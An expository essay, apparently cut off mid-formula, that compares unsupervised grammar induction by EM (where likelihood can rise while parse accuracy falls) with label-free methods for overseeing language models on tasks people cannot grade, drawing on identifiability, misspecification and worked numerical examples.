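# What unsupervised grammar induction shows about training AI systems without labels

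## Learning syntax without trees, and training models without labels

Unsupervised grammar induction is the task of learning a language's grammar from sentences alone, with no examples of correct grammatical analysis. Computational linguists have worked on it since the early 1990s, partly because most of the world's languages have little or no annotated text, and partly out of curiosity about how children learn syntax. The usual method is to define a model that could have produced the sentences, then adjust it to make them as probable as possible. The sentences do become more probable, but it is much less certain that the grammar improves too. That uncertainty bears on the newer problem of training AI systems on tasks where nobody can reliably say which answers are right.

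### A sentence and its trees

*Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (Noji, 2016) introduces the basic notions with the sentence "Mary met the senator". A part-of-speech tag gives a word's class: "met" is a past-tense verb, "the" a determiner, "senator" a noun. A parse tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Here "the" and "senator" form a noun phrase, "met" joins it to form a verb phrase, and "Mary" joins that to complete the sentence. A dependency tree has an arrow from each head word to the words that depend on it, with no phrases, so "met" governs "Mary" and "senator", and "senator" governs "the". "Parse" is used loosely for both kinds of tree.

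A treebank is a collection of sentences with syntax trees drawn by human annotators. For English, the usual choice is the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank. In *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, Liang and Klein (2008) trained a tagger on 49,208 of its sentences and a phrase-structure grammar on the 7,424 with at most ten words. In grammar induction, at least in principle, researchers withhold the annotators' trees (the gold annotation) from the learner and use them only to score the result.

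Tags are scored by accuracy, the share of words with the right tag. Phrases are scored by precision, the share of the parser's phrases that also occur in the gold tree, and recall, the share of the gold phrases that the parser found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either number is low. The gold tree for "Mary met the senator" has two phrases, "the senator" and "met the senator", not counting single words and the whole sentence, which every parser gets right automatically. A parser that outputs only "the senator" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 2/3. A parser that outputs "Mary met" and "the senator" has a precision and recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 1/2.

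An unsupervised model's tags and phrase labels are numbers instead of names, so someone has to decide that class 7 means "noun". Liang and Klein matched the model's classes to the treebank's in whatever way gave the highest accuracy. This favors the model and also uses a little of the gold annotation.

Dependency trees have their own measure, the attachment score, which is the share of words that the parser attaches to the right head. Some linguists hold that "the" is the head of "the senator", while the gold tree makes "senator" the head. A parser that follows those linguists attaches "the" to "met" and "senator" to "the". It gets two of the four words wrong by the gold tree and scores 50%, even though a linguist could defend its analysis. Noji calls this kind of evaluation flawed because several analyses can be correct under different theories and the treebank records only one. A low score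 is therefore evidence that a grammar is bad, but it doesn't quite prove it.

### Likelihood, and one round of EM

Since the learner has no trees to train on, it needs another objective to optimize. Suppose the model is a probabilistic grammar, a list of phrase-building rules with a probability for each. One rule might be that a verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it.

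The difficulty is that a sentence has many possible trees. Counting only the ways to split it in two, and then split the parts in two, and so on, four words allow 5 trees, ten words allow 4,862 and twenty words allow more than 1.7 billion. The likelihood of a sentence is the total probability of all of them:

p(x | θ) = Σ_z p(x, z | θ)

Here x is the sentence, z runs over its possible trees, and θ stands for the rule probabilities. For a collection of sentences, one adds up the logarithms of these totals. The tree z is the latent structure, meaning that it never appears in the data.

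A sentence's likelihood under a grammar is the sum of the probabilities the grammar gives its possible trees, regardless of how the probability is divided among them. Suppose grammar A gives the gold tree of some sentence a probability of 0.003, a rival tree 0.001, and every other tree zero, for a likelihood of 0.004. Grammar B gives the gold tree 0.001, the rival 0.005, and every other tree zero, for a likelihood of 0.006. Grammar B has the higher likelihood even though it ranks the wrong tree highest.

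Liang and Klein point out that learning depends only on the distribution of sentences, while the error that matters depends on the hidden structures. They sort the resulting failures into four kinds, and in their experiments likelihood rose while accuracy fell. We can call this likelihood-accuracy divergence, meaning that likelihood rises while agreement with the intended structure stays the same or falls.

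Finding the grammar with the highest likelihood is generally intractable, so researchers work towards a good one iteratively. The standard method, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from initial rule probabilities and updates them in rounds of two steps each.

In the expectation step, the algorithm weighs every possible tree of every sentence by its probability under the current grammar. Under grammar A the gold tree accounts for 0.003 of the total 0.004, so it gets a weight of 3/4 and the rival gets 1/4. A rule that occurs once in the gold tree and never in the rival then earns a credit of 3/4 of a use. The algorithm adds up these fractional counts over all the sentences. (It has a shortcut for doing so without listing billions of trees one by one.)

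The maximisation step gives each rule a new probability by dividing its count by the combined count of all the rules that expand the same kind of phrase. One would do the same calculation with a real treebank, using counts from the annotators' trees, but here the trees come from the model, each weighted by the model's current probabilities.

The next round then begins with the new grammar. A round never lowers the likelihood, but the process can stop at a local peak that depends on where it started. The same two steps also train models whose hidden part is a chain of tags or a dependency tree. The procedure never compares a tree with what a linguist would draw. Noji, surveying the field in 2016, treats it as well known that phrase-structure grammars learned this way are a poor match for the trees linguists consider correct.

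### Why anyone would train without labels

Likelihood is a label-free objective, meaning a training target computed from unlabelled data or from the model's own outputs, without human judgement of the answers. Another is predicting the next piece of text, which a large language model learns to do in the first stage of training. In later stages, developers usually train the model on people's demonstrations of good answers or on people's ratings of the model's answers.

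Human supervision works as long as the people know better than the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe two ways it fails. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up their mistakes, and a model that learns from ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They add that larger models probably won't fix this by themselves, because the problem is the training objective rather than a lack of ability. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that the problem may grow as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also point to the cost of human supervision and the growing difficulty of getting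 reliable ground truth once models reach or pass expert level in a specialised field.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compares people with a language model at picking which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for the model to learn from and 100 more to test human skill. They were right on 53.8% of the training examples and 60% of the test examples. The model reached 80% using labels that the paper's method had generated without human help, the same as with the true labels.

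That result is striking, but the task was rather special. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could check the 80% figure against recorded answers. When people are bad at a question, the problem is less serious if someone has recorded the answer than if nobody knows it.

The second problem is the one that matters for highly capable systems. Label-free oversight means using a label-free objective to steer a model on tasks where people cannot reliably grade the answers. Researchers call it unsupervised elicitation when the method draws accurate answers out of a pretrained model.

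Most of the relevant testing has been on two families of objective. The first rewards consistency between a model's judgements. Burns and colleagues search a model's internal activations for a signal that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, while Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. The second rewards agreement among a model's samples, so training reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often. This assumes that agreement correlates with correctness, as He and colleagues spell out.

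### The two problems side by side

In both problems the designer wants one quantity and training optimises another in its place, a proxy. Set out in a table, they look like this:

| | Grammar induction | Label-free oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Sentences, often as sequences of tags | Questions, together with the model's own answers and internal activations |
| Hidden | The tree behind each sentence | Which answers are correct |
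| Optimised | The likelihood of the sentences | Consistency between judgements, or agreement among samples |
| Wanted | The trees that linguists would draw | Correct answers |
| **Who can check (the largest difference)** | **Annotators, by way of a treebank** | **Nobody reliably, on the tasks that need the method** |

The two differ most in the last row. Researchers can use a treebank to detect failure in grammar induction, however imperfectly, but they have no such check when nobody can grade the answers. Without a treebank, a researcher in 1992 would have seen the likelihood rise and might well have concluded that the grammar was improving.

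Tests of label-free methods on language models avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers. Canavan and colleagues score every method against the true labels of a held-out test set, and note that no such labels would be available for real tasks beyond human capability. This is the sensible way to run an experiment, but it means that every accuracy figure for these methods comes from a task whose answers somebody could check, and that applying the figure to other tasks is an extrapolation.

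Another difference favours label-free oversight. EM has to build a grammar from a starting point that may contain almost no syntax. Wen and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model has already learned concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so training only has to draw them out. If they are right, the proxy only has to pick out a structure that is already there, which is easier than building one.

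So the comparison is an inference by analogy. No parsing experiment measured the truthfulness of a language model, and few published works have made the connection. The closest earlier work is probably Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, which argues that a model can predict the observed data well and still be wrong about its hidden variables. The risk is greatest when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

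In Steinhardt's example, an economist observes which drinks people buy and wants to infer how much they value each one. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The fitted model may then attribute the preference to some other factor that varies with the weather, or push the estimated values closer together so that chance can explain more of the choices. It can still predict purchases quite well while giving a distorted account of what people value. Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Steinhardt connects the problem to AI safety, because a system would also have to infer human values without observing them. He does not discuss grammar induction, but he does mention the hidden logical form behind a sentence, which is closely related.

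Grammar induction can inform three questions about label-free oversight. The first is whether optimising a proxy tends to find structure that nobody intended. The second is whether repairing a method to recover the intended structure brings human knowledge back in. If it does, the method may depend on knowledge that people lack on hard tasks. The third is whether greater capability, from larger models or more data, narrows or widens the gap between the proxy and the goal.

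## Why a better likelihood can come with a worse structure

Training on likelihood compares a model with the sentences and never with their trees. Suppose a true distribution p* produces each sentence x together with its correct tree z. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they match. For sentences and trees taken together, it splits into a sentence term and a tree term:

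KL(p*(x, z) ‖ p(x, z | θ)) = KL(p*(x) ‖ p(x | θ)) + E KL(p*(z | x) ‖ p(z | x, θ))

E is an average over the true distribution. With plenty of data, raising the likelihood amounts to shrinking the sentence term. Parsing accuracy depends on the tree term, which can shrink, stay the same or grow.

### Four kinds of error

The four kinds of failure that Liang and Klein distinguish are gaps on the way from the true distribution to the grammar that EM delivers. Let θ̂ be the grammar with the highest likelihood on the training sentences, and θ₂ a grammar with the highest likelihood on an unlimited supply of sentences. Several grammars may tie for that top likelihood, and θ₁ is whichever of them parses best. With Ê for an average over the training sentences, the gaps are:

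| Error | Gap | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | From p* to θ₁, the best parser among the maximisers of E log p(x \| θ) | A different model family or objective |
| Identifiability | From θ₁ to θ₂, any maximiser of E log p(x \| θ) | Outside information that breaks the tie |
| Estimation | From θ₂ to θ̂, the maximiser of Ê log p(x \| θ) | More sentences |
| Optimisation | From θ̂ to the grammar EM returns | Better search, and sometimes more sentences |

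Surprisingly, the table shows that more sentences can help with search. Liang and Klein fitted models to annotated text, generated artificial sentences from them, and trained new models on those sentences alone. This guaranteed that the model family included the correct model. One was a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats a sentence as the output of a chain of hidden word classes. With enough sentences, an HMM trained from an almost uniform start got about 90% of the tags right, roughly the same as when EM began from a supervised estimate. A phrase-structure grammar still scored 10 points lower than it did from a supervised start, but Liang and Klein expected more data to narrow that gap too.

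This is good news about EM, but only for data that the model family could have produced. More sentences and better search don't reduce the approximation or identifiability errors. If two grammars give every sentence the same probability, we can't tell which is better from sentences alone, however many we have. Approximation error would remain even if training happened to pick the best of the tied grammars. Training on annotated trees could find a better parser in the same family, so this error isn't simply a limit on what the family can express.

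Approximation error does require misspecification. If some parameter setting reproduced p* exactly, for both sentences and trees, both KL terms would be zero there. That setting would be θ₁, and it would have the highest possible likelihood. With unlimited data and perfect search, the only remaining source of error would be ties in likelihood.

### A phrase of three words

The phrase "the old senator" illustrates approximation error. Its tags are DT (determiner), JJ (adjective) and NN (noun), and in the gold tree the noun is the head of the other two words.

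This example uses the dependency model with valence (DMV), which Klein and Manning introduced in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (2004). The model builds a dependency tree from the head outwards. On each side of a head, it adds zero or more dependents, nearest first, until it stops, and it then does the same for each new dependent. The stopping probability depends on the head, the side and whether the head already has a dependent on that side. The probability of each dependent's tag depends only on the head and the side.

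Now suppose the training text is nothing but DT JJ NN, over and over. Liang and Klein state that a chain, in which NN heads JJ and JJ heads DT, can fit this text perfectly, while the intended tree cannot. The arithmetic is short. These are the best probabilities available to each tree:

| Decision | Intended tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence's head is NN | 1 | 1 |
| NN takes nothing on its right | 1 | 1 |
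| NN takes a first dependent on its left | 1 | 1 |
| That dependent is JJ | 1/2 | 1 |
| NN then takes another, or stops | 1/2 (another) | 1 (stops) |
| The other dependent is DT | 1/2 | – |
| NN stops after two | 1/2 | – |
| JJ takes a dependent on its left, or not | 1 (not) | 1 (takes one) |
| That dependent is DT, and JJ then stops | – | 1 |
| JJ takes nothing on its right, and DT takes nothing | 1 | 1 |
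| **Product** | **1/16** | **1** |

The halves arise because some parameters have to cover two different choices. In the intended tree, NN draws both left dependents from one distribution, so the probabilities of JJ and DT add up to at most 1 and their product is at most 1/4. One stopping probability also has to cover both continuing after JJ and stopping after DT, which contributes another factor of at most 1/4. In the chain, every head has at most one dependent on each side, so no parameter has to cover two different choices.

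EM cannot find the chain from a grammar in which adjectives never take dependents, because the chain then has zero probability. But suppose JJ has a 10% chance of taking DT as its dependent, with the other probabilities as in the middle column. The intended tree is then more probable at first, at 0.9/16, or about 0.056, compared with 0.1/4, or 0.025, for the chain. The first expectation step therefore gives the chain a weight of 31%. A single update reverses the order, raising the chain's weight to 73% in the second round, and it reaches 98% in the third. Over the same three rounds, the likelihood rises from 0.08 to 0.15 to 0.46.

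A real corpus also contains DT NN, JJ NN and many other sequences, so the effect is weaker than in a language with one phrase. Liang and Klein still use the example to explain a drift they saw when they trained the DMV on newspaper text.

*Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* (Hsu, Kakade and Liang, 2012) shows that three words allow seven dependency trees without crossing arrows. In five of them, including the chain, no head has two dependents on the same side, and by the arithmetic above each of those five can reach a probability of 1. The best of the five attach two of the three words correctly, counting the noun as correct when it heads the phrase, and the worst attach none. So in this tiny language, approximation error accounts for one wrongly attached word out of three, and identifiability error can account for the other two.

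The DMV is misspecified here, because no setting of its parameters matches a process that always attaches both words to the noun. Yet several settings match the output of that process exactly, so anyone without a treebank could not detect the fault with any test on sentences from the same source.

### Good predictions and wrong hidden values

Steinhardt makes the general version of this argument in his essay on misspecified models. The AI Alignment Forum republished the essay in a sequence on value learning, the attempt to infer people's wants from their behavior. The sequence's editor says the essay belongs there because such inference needs a model of human biases, and a model written by hand is likely to be incomplete and inaccurate.

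His economist infers from purchases how much people value their drinks. If her model is well specified, then with enough data and under some technical conditions, it gives the right distribution over those values. If the model is misspecified, it still returns numbers she may call utilities, but they may not measure how much people value their drinks.

Collecting more data doesn't fix the problem either. Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. To put numbers on his example, suppose the true relation is y = x². The best line for points spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1 and accounts for about 94% of the variation in y. Between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5. With enough points, we can estimate either slope as precisely as we like, but the line fitted between 0 and 1 still predicts about 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

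Steinhardt proposes requiring a model to predict well in many different settings, including ones that an intervention would create. This would help with the three-word phrase. Every grammar that gives DT JJ NN a probability of 1 gives the shorter phrase DT NN a probability of zero, while the intended structure, with its probabilities of 1/2, gives it 1/4. One sentence containing "the senator" would therefore show that the chain is wrong. But he concedes that it is less clear how to train for this, because there is usually no data from the other settings.

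A reader's comment under the republished essay objects that a system able to do scientific research would not keep fitting a straight line to points that trace a parabola. It would try other models until one appeared to be well specified. That seems right when the misfit is visible in the data. But this approach does not help with DT JJ NN, where the wrong grammar already fits as well as any grammar could.

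### Whether the fit determines the structure

A model family is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines the parameters. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly looser definition. They allow a finite number of parameter settings to give the same distribution, since renaming a grammar's hidden categories makes no real difference, and they ignore a negligible set of exceptional parameter values. To test a model family, they pick a parameter setting at random and compute the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which shows whether some small change to the setting would leave the observed distribution the same. If such a change exists, infinitely many grammars fit the data equally well.

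Probabilistic context-free grammars (PCFGs), the standard form of phrase-structure grammar, failed the test for sentences of three, four and five words, even when the test used the complete distribution of sentences. Hsu and colleagues believe PCFGs fail at every length. PCFGs passed on long enough sentences when they were restricted so that the two parts of each phrase were independent of each other. Simple dependency models also passed for sentences of at least three words.

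Two-word sentences are too short to determine all the parameters of one of these dependency models. The head is equally likely to be the first or second word, and a word chooses its dependent in the same way on both sides. The two orders of a given pair of words therefore have the same frequency, whichever word tends to be the head. With ten word types, the model has 99 free parameters, and the frequencies of pairs can fix only 54 of them. More two-word sentences would not raise that number, but three-word sentences do.

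So some syntactic models do have a unique best answer. But the result covers only typical parameter settings, and the grammars that give DT JJ NN a probability of 1 have parameters that are all zeros and ones, the kind of exception the definition excludes. The result also assumes that the sentences came from the model family. Label-free objectives for language models can be worse than grammars at singling out one answer, because features unrelated to truth can satisfy a consistency objective perfectly.

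Even if the family is identifiable, so that an exact match on the sentences would settle the grammar, real training only comes close. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, keeping the tree term of the divergence at or below 2ε² guarantees that the probability of any judgement based on the model's hidden structure is within ε of its true value. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the limit is 0.02, and for 1 point it is 0.0002. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a much cruder model may still rank the right tree first. But the limit applies to the tree term, and a near-perfect likelihood only guarantees that the sentence term is small.

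*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can give nearly the same probabilities and still represent words and contexts differently. The result covers a class of models, including next-word predictors, in which the probability of each word depends on how well a vector for the word lines up with a vector for the context. If the vectors are varied enough, two models with exactly the same probabilities must have the same vectors, up to a linear transformation, but the vectors may differ by more than that if the probabilities are only nearly the same.

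The proof uses pairs of models that differ in which direction stands for which word, and makes the word vectors longer and longer. With long vectors, almost all of the probability goes to a single word, and the arrangement of the others hardly affects the predictions. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a correlation measure that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rises above 0.001.

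Two trained image classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one arranged its images of trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The correlation between their representations was 0.55. The two models were not close in KL divergence, which was about 1.1, so they illustrate only that models can perform equally well with different representations, a weaker claim than the theorem's.

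### Proofs that hidden answers are recoverable

Learning without labels can still work, but it depends on assumptions, and some researchers have found assumptions strong enough for a proof.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. They acknowledge that this is impossible without assumptions, since inputs could relate to correct answers in any way. They assume that each input divides into three parts, or views, which are independent once the correct answer is fixed. They also assume that the loss is a sum of one term for each view and a term that does not involve the answer.

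A simplified case shows how it works. Three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, each from its own view, and their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% whether the correct answer is yes or no. If their errors are independent, classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. Classifiers 1 and 3 agree on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Somebody who knows only these agreement rates can work backwards. Write c for twice an agreement rate minus 1, and a₁ for the accuracy of classifier 1:

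(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

This gives the correct figure, a₁ = 0.9, without any labels. It also gives a₁ = 0.1, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three classifiers had yes and no swapped. Steinhardt and Liang's general method has the same ambiguity. When they train a model, they assume a starting model that matches the labels correctly on average, which might come from a small labelled set.

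Steinhardt and Liang's theorem does not require the true distribution to belong to any particular family or resemble the training data, so their method can work under the misspecification that makes likelihood unreliable. However, it depends entirely on the three views being independent. If the three classifiers are copies of one that is right 70% of the time, they agree on every question, and the formula returns an accuracy of 100%. Repeated samples from one language model seem closer to these copies than to independent views, because any error in the model can affect all of them. This is an inference from the theorem, since Steinhardt and Liang did not test language models.

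With only three yes-or-no views, we can hardly check the independence assumption without labels. Three answers form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent measurements. There are also seven unknowns: the share of questions whose answer is yes and two error rates for each of the three classifiers. That leaves almost nothing for a test. Additional views would supply more measurements than unknowns, and the extra measurements could reveal some violations of independence. But they could not establish that the views are independent given the correct answer rather than given a popular mistake.

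In their main experiment, Steinhardt and Liang built test images that satisfied the three-view assumption. For each image, they chose a digit, sampled three handwritten examples of it and interleaved the pixels. Their error estimates stayed close to the true error as they distorted the images' brightness, but building such images requires knowing the labels. They call the assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and leave open whether the method can tolerate partial dependence.

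Translation is a second case. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when one could translate a source such as sperm whale calls without any parallel text. Their method selects the translator whose English output is most plausible overall under a prior that a language model could supply. They assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, that it never gives two source texts the same translation, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. The two languages must also have some common ground.

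Their toy example uses Welsh. A learner has the Welsh sentence "bwytaodd siarc siarc" and, among some English sentences, "sharks eat sharks". Only "siarc" and "sharks" occur twice in one sentence, so they probably correspond, and the identification then helps to place the words around them. Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this to random networks of facts and bound the share of sentences that the method mistranslates:

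error ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

Here n is the number of concepts in the target language, r the number in the source language, d the average number of facts per concept, α the agreement between the two sets of facts, and m the number of source sentences. Only the square-root term shrinks as m grows. The other term reflects ambiguity, such as two groups of animals whose eating habits form the same pattern, and halving α makes it four times as large. More facts per concept reduce this term, so more complex languages are easier to translate.

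It is unclear whether anyone could tell that such a translation had succeeded. Goldwasser and colleagues say that millions of fluent and mutually consistent translations would be a positive sign, but they also point out that translations can match the prior closely and predict well whether or not they are correct. Two beings might converse through a faulty translator and both find it natural. Watching the whales could perhaps test the common ground, but that evidence would come from outside the text. The experiments that support the bounds used artificial languages generated from the theory's own models.

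### Two effects of greater capability

If misspecification causes the failures, a richer model should help, and for the three-word phrase it partly does. If the DMV's probabilities depend on exactly how many dependents a head already has, the noun can take JJ first with probability 1, take DT second with probability 1, and then stop. The intended tree then has a probability of 1, which eliminates the approximation error.

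However, all seven trees now reach a probability of 1. The richer model can choose the right tree, which the original DMV could not, but the likelihood does not favor that tree over the other six. Depending on where EM starts, the model could get anywhere from none to all three of the words right.

Liang and Klein give less artificial examples of the same effect. If the data come from an HMM with K hidden states, a model with K + 1 states can split any one of them in two and produce exactly the same sentences. A PCFG trained on that data can imitate the HMM equally well with trees that always branch left or trees that always branch right. The analogous worry for label-free oversight is that a more capable language model may represent both the truth and what a typical person believes more accurately. Either might satisfy a consistency-based objective equally well.

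Flexible models do not always produce ties, though. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) study neural networks that can approximate any distribution. They prove that the hidden variables are unique, up to simple transformations such as rotation and rescaling, if those variables follow a mixture of bell curves and the network is made of linear pieces. This is encouraging, but the unique hidden variables can still be wrong. A model family that can approximate any data can also fit data from a process with quite different hidden variables, and a good fit would not reveal the mistake.

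Some evidence suggests that larger networks also converge. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers on synthetic data, with layers from 16 to 256 units wide, and found that the wider networks had more similar representations across training runs. So even where ties are possible in principle, larger networks may tend to settle on the same solution. But the networks in this test had two-dimensional representations and learned from labels, and agreement between runs does not show that the shared solution is the intended one.

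The second translation model of Goldwasser and colleagues puts both effects into one formula. Its error bound is proportional to

log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| the number of texts in the source language, m the number of those texts in the sample, and α now the share of possible texts that count as nonsense in both languages. A larger family of translators raises the bound. A richer language lowers it, if the sample grows to match. Training a more capable model usually means increasing both the model and the data, so the theory allows the gap between the proxy and the goal to narrow or to widen. To find out which happens, one has to compare models of different sizes on data whose hidden structure somebody already knows.

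## Experiments that start from the correct analysis

A grammar trained on raw text may parse badly for either of two reasons. There may be a better grammar with a higher likelihood, which EM missed because it stopped at a local maximum. Or the worse grammar may have the higher likelihood, in which case a better search would not help. Most of the early experiments could not show which was responsible.

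### Training from an uninformed start

In *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora* (1992), Carroll and Charniak tried to recover a small dependency grammar they had written. They generated about 10,000 words of artificial sentences from it, listed rules that could have produced them, and used EM to estimate the rules' probabilities. By their own account, the results were terrible. By the time the program had worked up to eight-word sentences, the most probable rule for a pronoun gave it a verb as a dependent. The program had already deleted the correct rule, in which a pronoun has no dependents.

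The program failed because its search missed a grammar that scored better. The learned grammar had a cross-entropy of 1.245 bits per word, while the correct grammar, trained on the same sentences, reached 1.220. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode each word, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. Carroll and Charniak then tried 300 random starting points and got 300 different grammars, none of them correct. The program recovered the correct grammar only when they ruled out six kinds of dependency in advance, such as a verb depending on a pronoun.

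A toy example in the same paper has the opposite problem. Its five sentences are "noun verb", "verb noun", "verb", "det noun verb" and "verb det noun", where "det" is a determiner. Carroll and Charniak expected the determiner to depend on the noun, but a grammar that attaches the determiner and the noun separately to the verb fits equally well, at 1.054 bits per word. Within six rounds, EM had eliminated every rule that belonged to neither grammar, and over the next fourteen it settled on the second grammar. The search had worked, since the grammar they expected has no higher likelihood.

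Pereira and Schabes (1992), in *Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora*, used real language, in the form of tag sequences from spoken requests for air-travel information. They trained one grammar on 700 raw sentences and another on the same sentences with the Treebank's brackets, which restricted EM to trees that did not cross them. Both grammars began with random probabilities for the same 4,095 rules. After 75 rounds, the results were:

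| Training text | Cross-entropy of the sentences | Phrases compatible with the Treebank, on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.95 | 37.35% |
| Bracketed | 2.97 | 90.36% |

A phrase is compatible if it doesn't partly overlap a Treebank phrase. In a sentence ending with "to San Francisco", the raw grammar grouped "Francisco" with the full stop. Pereira and Schabes explain that a noun often comes just before the final punctuation, so the pair looks like a unit.

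The raw grammar fits the sentences slightly better and parses them far worse. This doesn't prove that the objective is at fault, because both runs could have stopped at local peaks, and some third grammar might have had much better likelihood and excellent trees. Something like this happened when Pereira and Schabes trained on an artificial language of palindromes. Raw training got stuck at a cross-entropy of 1.44, while bracketed training reached 0.88. The same language also showed a problem with the objective. With a couple of other starting points and samples, raw training achieved the better cross-entropy, but its bracketing accuracy never exceeded 69%, while accuracy with brackets was always above 90%.

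Researchers at the time tended to emphasise problems with the search. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* (Yuret, 1998) attributes the failures to the number of possible grammars, the complexity of the estimation and local maxima. It cites Carl de Marcken's argument that correcting one wrong attachment may require three phrase categories to switch their most probable rules simultaneously. EM cannot make such a switch because it would have to pass through less likely grammars.

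### Taggers that begin with the right tags

A better test is to start EM at the correct analysis. The researcher estimates the model's parameters by counting in the gold annotation, then removes the annotation and runs EM on the sentences alone, so EM starts from a good model. No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the training sentences, so if accuracy on those sentences falls, the new parameters have a likelihood at least as high but produce a worse hidden structure.

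Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, ran this test with an HMM tagger in which each tag depends on the previous two and each word depends on its tag. The text was about a million words of news from the Associated Press. A dictionary listed the tags each word could have, so even random choices were right 77% of the time. Merialdo estimated starting models from various amounts of hand-tagged text, then ran ten rounds of EM on all 40,186 training sentences without their tags. These are the percentages of words tagged correctly in 2,000 other sentences:

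| Hand-tagged sentences used for the start | Before EM | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| 40,186 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 95.2 |

EM improves a poor tagger but makes a good one worse. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.2%, and the number of errors rose 60%, from 1,365 to 2,183. The drop in accuracy is small partly because almost half the words had only one possible tag, so the tagger could not get them wrong.

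Merialdo also tried to limit the loss of accuracy by holding the tag probabilities of the 1,000 most frequent words constant. Accuracy still fell in every round, and errors rose to 1,784 after ten rounds, an increase about half as large as before. Merialdo points out that this kind of training assumes the correct model is the one whose tags best predict the words, and nothing guarantees that the linguist's tags predict them best.

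Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, reached similar conclusions with other corpora. (Baum-Welch is EM applied to an HMM.) Elworthy spoiled parts of the starting model to see which mattered. In twelve runs, the model started with word-tag probabilities from hand-tagged text, and accuracy peaked within three rounds and then declined. In another twelve, Elworthy replaced those probabilities with the overall frequencies of the tags, and accuracy generally kept rising. A model that started with no useful probabilities did badly. On one corpus, it tagged at most 75% of ambiguous words correctly in thirty rounds, while choosing each word's most frequent tag gave 89%.

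Elworthy explains that EM moves toward a model of similar quality in each case, so accuracy rises or falls depending on where it starts. Merialdo's figures fit this fairly well. The model that started with 100 tagged sentences was 7.0 points less accurate than the one that started with all of them, and ten rounds of EM reduced the gap to 2.6 points, partly by making the better model worse.

### The same test with trees

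Liang and Klein extended the design from tags to trees. They trained an HMM with 45 hidden states, a PCFG with 11 phrase categories, and a DMV on 25,523 Wall Street Journal sentences of up to 20 words. Each model began with parameters counted from gold annotation. As EM ran, the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell. They plot this for the PCFG over 100 rounds and report that the other two models behave similarly, but do not give figures for the drop in accuracy.

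EM moves away from the correct parameters because the expectation step replaces the annotators' counts with the model's own. If the annotators marked 1,000 words as adjectives, but the model's expected count for the same sentences without tags is 1,100, the maximisation step uses 1,100. The next round then starts with a slightly stronger tendency to tag words as adjectives. EM would leave the parameters alone only if the model's expected counts equalled the annotators' counts.

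To find out what changed after that, Liang and Klein built a second model, which they call a meta-model, of how the predictions changed from one round to the next. They could not just inspect the parameters, because EM was adjusting hundreds of thousands of them at once. The meta-model resembles a program that matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation.

The meta-model breaks each prediction into small parts. For a PCFG, a part is a rule together with the stretch of words it covers and the point where it splits them. Parts that appear both before and after the round drop out. Each remaining new part must have replaced some old part, and the probability of the whole set of changes is

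p(new parts | old parts) = Π_new Σ_old (1/Z) e^(−3d) p(c′ | c, r)

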